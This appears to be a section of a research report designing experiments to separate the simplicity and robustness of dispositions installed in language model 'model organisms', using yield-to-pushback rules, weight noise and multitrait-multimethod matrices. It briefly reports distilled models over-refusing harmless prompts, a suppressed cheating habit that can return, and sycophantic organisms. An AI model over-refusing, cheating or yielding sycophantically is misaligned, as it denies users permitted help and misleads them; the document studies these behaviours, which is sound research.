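The most direct evidence on distillation comes from *Imprinting* (2026), which trained student models on a task using teachers that balanced safety against practical usefulness differently. The students gained the intended ability and also moved toward their own teacher's disposition. With teachers based on Qwen3-32B, this happened for all three student models, and students of the unmodified teacher fell between the students of the other two teachers. The effect was weaker and less consistent with teachers based on Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

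*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32.00% of harmless prompts in a test of moral judgment, compared with 0.52% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. Because it didn't compare the distilled models with their teachers, the difference doesn't show whether a disposition was lost, copied or created. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) cites evidence that distilled models can match a teacher's main score and still differ from it in what they refuse. Distilled models can acquire a disposition that nobody meant to teach, or lose one that the main score doesn't measure. None of these studies tested whether simpler dispositions transfer more reliably.

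## How could an experiment measure the two separately?

Nobody seems to have measured both the simplicity and the robustness of a set of dispositions with fully separate methods, but most of the parts of such an experiment exist in published work. An experiment could combine them by installing a range of dispositions in copies of one base model, then measuring each disposition's simplicity and robustness with procedures that have as little in common as possible.

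### One base model and one rate

Each conversation could start with a multiple-choice question that the base model answers correctly, and the user would then dispute the answer. Each disposition would be a rule for when the model yields, such as "always" or "only if the user claims to be a teacher". The score would be the share of conversations covered by the rule in which the model switches to a different answer letter, so no grader would have to interpret the reply. The experimenters would fix the conversations, rules and scoring in advance and train one model organism for each rule.

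All the organisms should yield at the same rate before anyone damages them. Otherwise a disposition that starts at 95% could look more robust than one that starts at 60% just because it has further to fall. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) matched rates this way. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the rates were similar. On held-out prompts, nearly all versions of a quirk came within six percentage points of a reference version. The quirks rarely appeared in unrelated conversations (0.14% of replies on average). The matched versions still differed greatly in how easily interpretability tools could reveal the quirk, so networks may store a behavior differently even when they show it equally often.

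Tuning the learning rate separately for each rule would conflict with the later need to keep the training method constant. A simpler option is to set the rate of yielding through the training data. If the training replies yield in a random 80% of the conversations the rule covers, a well-trained model will yield about 80% of the time whether the rule is short or long, as long as the experimenters sample its answers instead of always taking the most likely one. The randomness should add almost nothing to the excess description length (EDL), which excludes unpredictable labels.

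Two models can show a disposition at the same rate even if one of them is impaired in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two organisms that both display their quirk about 71% of the time. On an ordinary chat question, one responds normally and the other keeps repeating itself. A disposition in the second model could seem fragile only because the whole model was close to breaking down, so the experimenters should also measure general abilities before and after they damage each model.

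### Separate instruments

The experimenters can measure simplicity with two quantities, program length with a compressed prompt and EDL. Neither definition involves damage to the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the final program, not the search that found it, so each rule should get the same search effort, for example 200 candidate prompts. The EDL runs should be separate from the runs that produce the organisms. Otherwise a lucky run could give both a low EDL and a sturdy network, and that luck would make the two measures correlate.

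Weight noise and quantization are robustness tests that are independent of both simplicity measures by construction. Rephrasing or translating the conversation is also independent of both, but adding instructions that oppose the disposition is not, because program length is also measured by prompting here. EDL is also measured by training, so further training is a fair robustness test only against program length. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) offers a model for this test. The study suppresses a habit of cheating, then checks whether it returns when the model is trained on either the data that first taught the habit or 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. Unrelated data is better here because it contains no direct instruction to yield or hold firm. If the training data instead consists of replies that hold firm, they should be as long as the original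 replies, since Rao and colleagues traced much of an apparently instant reversal to reply length.

A robustness score also has to measure whether the organism still distinguishes the conversations its rule covers from the others. Suppose an organism yields in 80% of the conversations its rule covers and 4% of the others, a gap of 76 percentage points. After noise is added, it yields in 70% and 50%, a gap of 20 points. It has kept only about a quarter of the disposition, even though it yields almost as often as before in the conversations the rule covers.

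### One rule with different degrees of robustness

To get causal evidence, the experimenters can first keep the rule fixed and change only how robustly the network stores it, since a correlation across dispositions can't show what causes what.

In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately for a capability. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with and without random noise in the weights. The noise was proportional to the largest weight in each filter (a small group of weights), so rescaling the weights couldn't reduce the noise's effect.

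| Noise during training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at noise 0.05 | Accuracy at noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 78.7% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.08 | 77.1% | 71.0% | 61.4% |

The first two classifiers are almost equally accurate without noise, but their accuracy differs by 14 points at a noise level of 0.05. At every noise level tested, the best results came from training with more noise than was used in the test, which suggests a way to produce a large difference in robustness.

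*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) applies a related method to language models. It tries to make the removal of knowledge last with sharpness-aware minimization, which trains the weights so that the loss stays low even if they shift slightly in a harmful direction. It then retrains the models on the removed material or on unrelated data, and averages the results over five trials.

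The experimenters could also add redundancy. For example, they could put adapters in four layers and switch off three at random in each training step, so that each adapter learns to produce the disposition on its own. This might work for dispositions, since Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's models spread refusal over more neurons.

The prompt's length depends only on the rule and the base model, so it is the same whatever the method. The comparison therefore tests measures that depend on the training run or the finished weights, not program length. For instance, if the EDL under noisy training changes with robustness, it is probably measuring robustness in part.

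The comparison also shows how much robustness can vary when the rule stays the same, and any effect of simplicity can be judged against that variation. If noise during training raises a disposition's survival by 40 points and a much simpler rule raises it by only 4 (invented figures), simplicity matters little in practice.

Training with noise might push the model toward a different rule, such as "always yield" in place of "yield to teachers", because the condition is harder to preserve. The experimenters therefore need to retest the model after the noisy training on conversations the rule doesn't cover.

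### One recipe with longer and longer rules

The second manipulation keeps the training recipe fixed and lengthens the rule. A rule can be a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about the conversation. At depth 1, the tree has one question, such as whether the user claims to be a teacher, and assigns "yield" or "hold firm" to each answer. At depth 2, another question follows each answer, and so on. If the questions come from a list of 16, specifying each question takes 4 bits and specifying each final outcome takes 1 bit.

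| Depth | Questions | Outcomes | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 36 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 76 |

These lengths are for descriptions written as trees, and some questions may be much easier for the base model than others. The experimenters should therefore check that program length and EDL also rise with tree depth.

Organisms of this type already exist in the Pando suite, which Zhong and colleagues released in 2026. Each is a small Gemma model trained to follow a hidden decision rule, such as one for deciding whether to buy a car based on its attributes. Wang and colleagues took 80 of these organisms, 20 at each rule depth from 1 to 4, and retrained each from the same base model, keeping the rule but changing the training method. They were studying interpretability tools, so they did not test how well the rules survive damage.

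Adding conditions to a trigger makes it rarer, so the model sees fewer examples of it. If each condition holds independently in half of the conversations, a trigger with three conditions applies in only one conversation in eight. Trees avoid this problem when half of the outcomes are "yield" and each answer is equally likely, because the model should then yield equally often at every depth.

A fixed recipe means the same optimizer, learning rate, adapter, number of examples and number of steps. But a model that learns a short rule early will then train on it for longer than a model that learns a long rule, and the extra training may make the short rule more robust. The experimenters could repeat the comparison with each organism stopped at the first checkpoint that reaches the target rate. If depth affects survival only when all organisms train for the same number of steps, the extra training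 is the more likely cause.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two measures can correlate because they measure related things or because they use similar methods. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) addressed this problem in psychology. In one of its examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently had more to do with how children rate one another in general than with courtesy.

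Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and examining all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, and they should agree more than measures of different traits do, even when those traits are measured by the same method.

Here the traits are simplicity and robustness, and the methods could be prompting and training.

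| Trait | Measured by prompting | Measured by training |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Length of the shortest prompt that produces the disposition | EDL |
| Robustness | Survival when new instructions oppose the disposition | Survival under further training |

Further training uses the same instrument as EDL, so the matrix can show how much the shared method contributes to the correlations. In the next table, the experimenters have reversed the two length measures so that higher scores mean simpler dispositions. All the correlations are invented.

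| Pair of measures | What they share | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length and EDL | Simplicity | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Opposing instructions and further training | Robustness | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Prompt length and opposing instructions | Prompting | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| EDL and further training | Training | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Prompt length and further training | Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| EDL and opposing instructions | Neither | 0.15 | 0.25 |

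Pattern A is evidence that the two properties are separate, because measures of the same trait agree much better than measures that share only a method. In pattern B, the method affects the correlations more than the trait does. A researcher who computed only the 0.70 correlation between EDL and further training would have concluded that simple dispositions last longer, although the other measures provide little evidence for this.

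Simplicity and robustness can be separate properties and still be correlated. In pattern A, the two pairs of measures that share neither trait nor method have an average correlation of 0.175. A common correction for imperfect measures divides this by the geometric mean of the two same-trait correlations, about 0.67, which gives an estimated correlation of 0.26 between simplicity and robustness themselves. The same calculation gives 0.82 for pattern B, which therefore shows little sign of two distinct traits. If all six correlations were around 0.7, the four measures might all reflect a single property, such as how readily the base model takes up a behavior.

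It is usually easier to show that measures of the same trait agree than to show that they separate it from other traits. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied three of Campbell and Fiske's criteria to personality traits in simulated users. Measures of the same trait agreed significantly in 99% of 360 tests, but only 71% of the tests showed them agreeing more than different traits measured by the same method. All three criteria were met in 68% of the tests.

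Shared graders can produce a strong method effect. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how benchmarks rank 53 models. When benchmarks scored by a language model were separated from the others, sharing that type of scoring strongly predicted similar rankings, while sharing a concept such as refusal or reasoning did not. If one language model grades every measure in the matrix, its biases alone could make the measures correlate.

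Campbell and Fiske also point out that researchers can show a trait to be distinct only from the other traits in the matrix. Simplicity could turn out to be distinct from robustness and still be hard to separate from how common the behavior was in the pretraining data.

### How many dispositions are enough?

With 20 dispositions, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.21 to 0.82, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong. Small samples are common in this kind of work. For example, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) computes its matrix across 25 models.

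The matrix depends on differences between correlations, which are harder to establish than individual correlations. In pattern A, EDL correlates at 0.70 with prompt length and at 0.35 with survival under further training. The table gives an approximate 95% interval for each.

| Number of dispositions | Interval for 0.70 | Interval for 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 | −0.11 to 0.69 |
| 80 | 0.57 to 0.80 | 0.14 to 0.53 |

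The intervals overlap so much with 20 dispositions that pattern A would be hard to distinguish from its opposite, but they no longer overlap with 80, the number of Pando organisms that Wang and colleagues retrained.

Training five networks on each of 20 rules gives 100 networks but only 20 dispositions. The extra runs make each rule's score more precise, but the number of rules still limits what one can conclude about rules in general. Desai and colleagues faced a similar problem and resampled whole families of related models to compute confidence intervals. Here the experimenters would resample whole rules, each with all its training runs.

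The choice of rules also affects the result. Campbell and Fiske note that a narrow range of a trait lowers its correlations with everything else, so twenty rules of nearly equal length could hide a real effect. A set containing only depths 1 and 4 would exaggerate the correlation. Reporting how many points of survival a disposition loses with each added level of depth helps, because that figure depends less on the mixture of rules.

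### Failures and their signs

The base model may already have the disposition. If so, it scores above the target before training, or its EDL is close to zero even though the finished organism reaches the target. A dormant tendency may produce neither sign, but the model would probably learn a rule matching that tendency much faster than other rules of the same depth. For example, Blank and colleagues' model already yielded nearly always to users who named a wrong option, so a rule about such users would be a poor choice for it.

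If the damage is so mild that every disposition survives (a ceiling effect) or so severe that none does (a floor effect), the survival scores are nearly identical and their correlation with simplicity falls toward zero. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks on which the best model was barely ahead of the median one. In this experiment, a pilot run could find the noise level at which the average organism keeps about half of its disposition, and the main run could test a few levels on either side.

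Grader noise becomes a problem if the experimenters replace multiple-choice answers with free-form replies. Kane and colleagues had their grader score sycophancy from 0 to 100, but its instructions describe only the scores 0, 75 and 100, so a reply that half agrees with the user could reasonably get many different scores. If the grader is noisy, the same replies will get different scores when graded again. If repeated measurements of each property correlate at only 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 between the properties will appear as about 0.3.

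Organisms can also differ in the size of their updates. Kane and colleagues trained their sycophantic organism on 7,232 examples and its control on 3,616, with five passes through the data for each, so the organism trained for about twice as many steps. This needn't undermine their comparison, but in a test of robustness the longer training could produce a larger update. Soligo and colleagues used noise proportional to the update, and with that method a larger update also receives more noise. If survival follows the norm of the update more closely than the depth of the rule, differences in update size may explain the result. But adjusting for the norm could remove a real effect, since long rules may survive badly because they need large updates. The experimenters should therefore report the results with and without the adjustment.

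Repeating part of the study with another optimizer or learning rate would show whether the results depend on that choice. The ranking of the rules by EDL may change, because Donoway and colleagues define EDL relative to a training algorithm. The correlation between EDL and survival under further training may also disappear. The effect of rule depth on survival under weight noise should depend less on the optimizer, but it also needs checking, because different optimizers can learn the same rule with weights that differ in how well they tolerate noise.
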